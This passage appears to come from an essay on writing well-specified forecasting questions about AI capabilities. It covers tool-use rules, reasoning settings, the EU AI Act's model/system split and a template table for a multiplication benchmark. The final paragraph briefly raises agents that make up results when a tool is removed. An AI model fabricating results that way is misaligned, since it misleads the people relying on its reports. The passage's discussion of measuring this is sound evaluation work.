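The vague wording hurts even the forecaster who handles it perfectly. If the question had stated the rule on tools, the best forecast would have been 0.99 or 0.3, with an expected score of

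$$0.6 \times (0.99 \times 0.01) + 0.4 \times (0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.090 .$$

The remaining 0.114, more than half of the 0.204, comes only from not knowing what the judge will accept. The outcome is also a single yes or no, so readers can't tell from a bad score whether the forecaster misjudged the models or the rules.

The forecast for a model without tools also depends on how much reasoning the model uses. It would be far higher than 0.3 for the best models of 2026 with high reasoning, and much lower for GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting. A question that bans tools but doesn't mention reasoning is therefore still ambiguous in large part.

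### How current questions handle tools

Some forecasting questions are clear about whether tools are allowed. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, one question was whether OpenAI would release a model in 2025 that could reliably multiply 20-digit numbers. The model had to get at least 90 out of 100 answers right without code or external tools. The rules didn't specify the reasoning setting or the number of attempts allowed. The number of attempts matters because a model whose true accuracy is 88% would pass a 100-problem test about a third of the time, but would have about a 70% chance of passing at least one of three separate tests.

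By contrast, another Manifold question, about whether AI can beat the question's creator at mathematics, counts running code as part of the AI because it isn't specifically about language models. Both rules are sensible, since each fits its question's purpose.

The most detailed rules come from the AI 2026 forecasting survey, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*. They permit tools, harnesses and other aids as long as these give no unfair advantage over the people in the comparison. The AI must also cost no more than paying people for the same result. Suppose paying people to solve ten problems would cost $10 for the first, $20 for the second and so on up to $100, and the AI solves six. The six cheapest cost $210 together, and each of the four unsolved problems adds $60, the highest cost among those six, so the AI may use up to $450 of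 computing. The rules also exclude harnesses that automatically grade several attempts and keep the best, if people don't get the same chance.

Other questions leave the configuration to whoever publishes the score. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses the Center for AI Safety's reported score for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when "an AI model" would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success on METR's benchmark. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) by 2028. These forecasts are about systems, despite the word "model", because METR measures agents with tools. Naming a publisher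 prevents disputes over whose number counts, but forecasters still have to find out how the publisher runs its tests and whether that could change.

When a question has no rule on tool use, forecasters assume one or the judge adds one later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026*, which resolved No, had "tool use is not allowed" among the listed reasons for a lower probability. A forecaster who assumed that tools were allowed should have given a higher probability for the same models.

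A Manifold question asked whether language models can generalize to large-number arithmetic. On 6 January 2026, its creator clarified that models that reason at length could count, reported that Claude Opus had succeeded at 100-digit arithmetic, and resolved the question as Yes. Traders who had assumed that models had to answer directly lost because of this late clarification, no matter how well they understood the models. The question also required that the model's training contain no large-number arithmetic, which nobody outside Anthropic can check for Claude.

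Even a clear rule may be impossible to enforce. Manifold's *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought by 2026?* barred written reasoning. When one trader reported that GPT-5.1 Instant could do the task, another asked for evidence that the model wasn't doing some brief hidden reasoning. Nobody outside the company can check this when the model is closed.

### Models and systems in EU law

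The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Companies that supply systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, have duties that include making the system accurate and robust. Companies that supply general-purpose models have a different set of duties.

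The Act identifies the most powerful models mainly by the computation used to train them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Adding a search engine or a better harness doesn't increase that total, so a model can gain abilities after release without coming any closer to the threshold, a gap that Davidson and colleagues described. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, so the legal category of a "model" already covers part of the system.

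Regulating models is practical because a few companies train the leading ones, while thousands build products on them, and a regulator can't examine every product. But many forecasts shouldn't focus on the model. A forecast of which models will pass the threshold should extrapolate training computation, but a forecast of how often a recruitment system will wrongly reject applicants has to cover the whole system, including what it does when a search fails.

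### A template for a well-formed question

A good forecasting question specifies everything, apart from the AI itself, that could change the answer. The table shows one possible version of the multiplication question.

| Item to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 products of two random 20-digit numbers, generated on the day of the test |
| Pass mark | At most 10 wrong answers, with every digit counting |
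| Model | Any model on public sale by 31 December 2027, named by its exact version |
| Reasoning | The highest setting on sale |
| Tools | Run A: code interpreter on, with its use optional. Run B: all tools off and their descriptions removed |
| Harness | A published prompt, with no retries and no checking of answers |
| Budget | At most 100,000 tokens per product |
| Tester | A named organisation, which publishes the logs within a month |
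| Hidden tools | If the maker won't confirm that its servers ran no code, run B doesn't count |

The pass mark and the number of cases need to be specified together. A model with a true accuracy of 99.5% would pass this test about 99% of the time, while a model with 98% would pass about 1% of the time. With only 100 products and at most one error allowed, the 98% model would pass about 40% of the time.

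Forecasters then give a probability for each run. Because the tester carries out both runs, each forecast can get a Brier score without waiting for the tool to fail in real use. Forecasters can also predict how often the model will call the interpreter in run A, since a system may pass while skipping calls that would matter on harder numbers.

Users can weight the two probabilities by how likely they are to have code execution. Suppose the forecasts are 0.99 with the interpreter and 0.3 without it, and a hospital sees a 20% chance that its security team will disable code execution. The chance that its installation would pass is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.85. For a bank that never allows code execution, the chance is 0.3.

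Forecast questions about long jobs need more detail, because the model also does work between tool calls. The tester should run the same jobs with each important tool removed in turn, and the question should state whether the harness tells the model that the tool is gone. The question should also count how often the system stops and reports the missing tool and how often it makes up a result, because the completion rate may be equally low in both cases.
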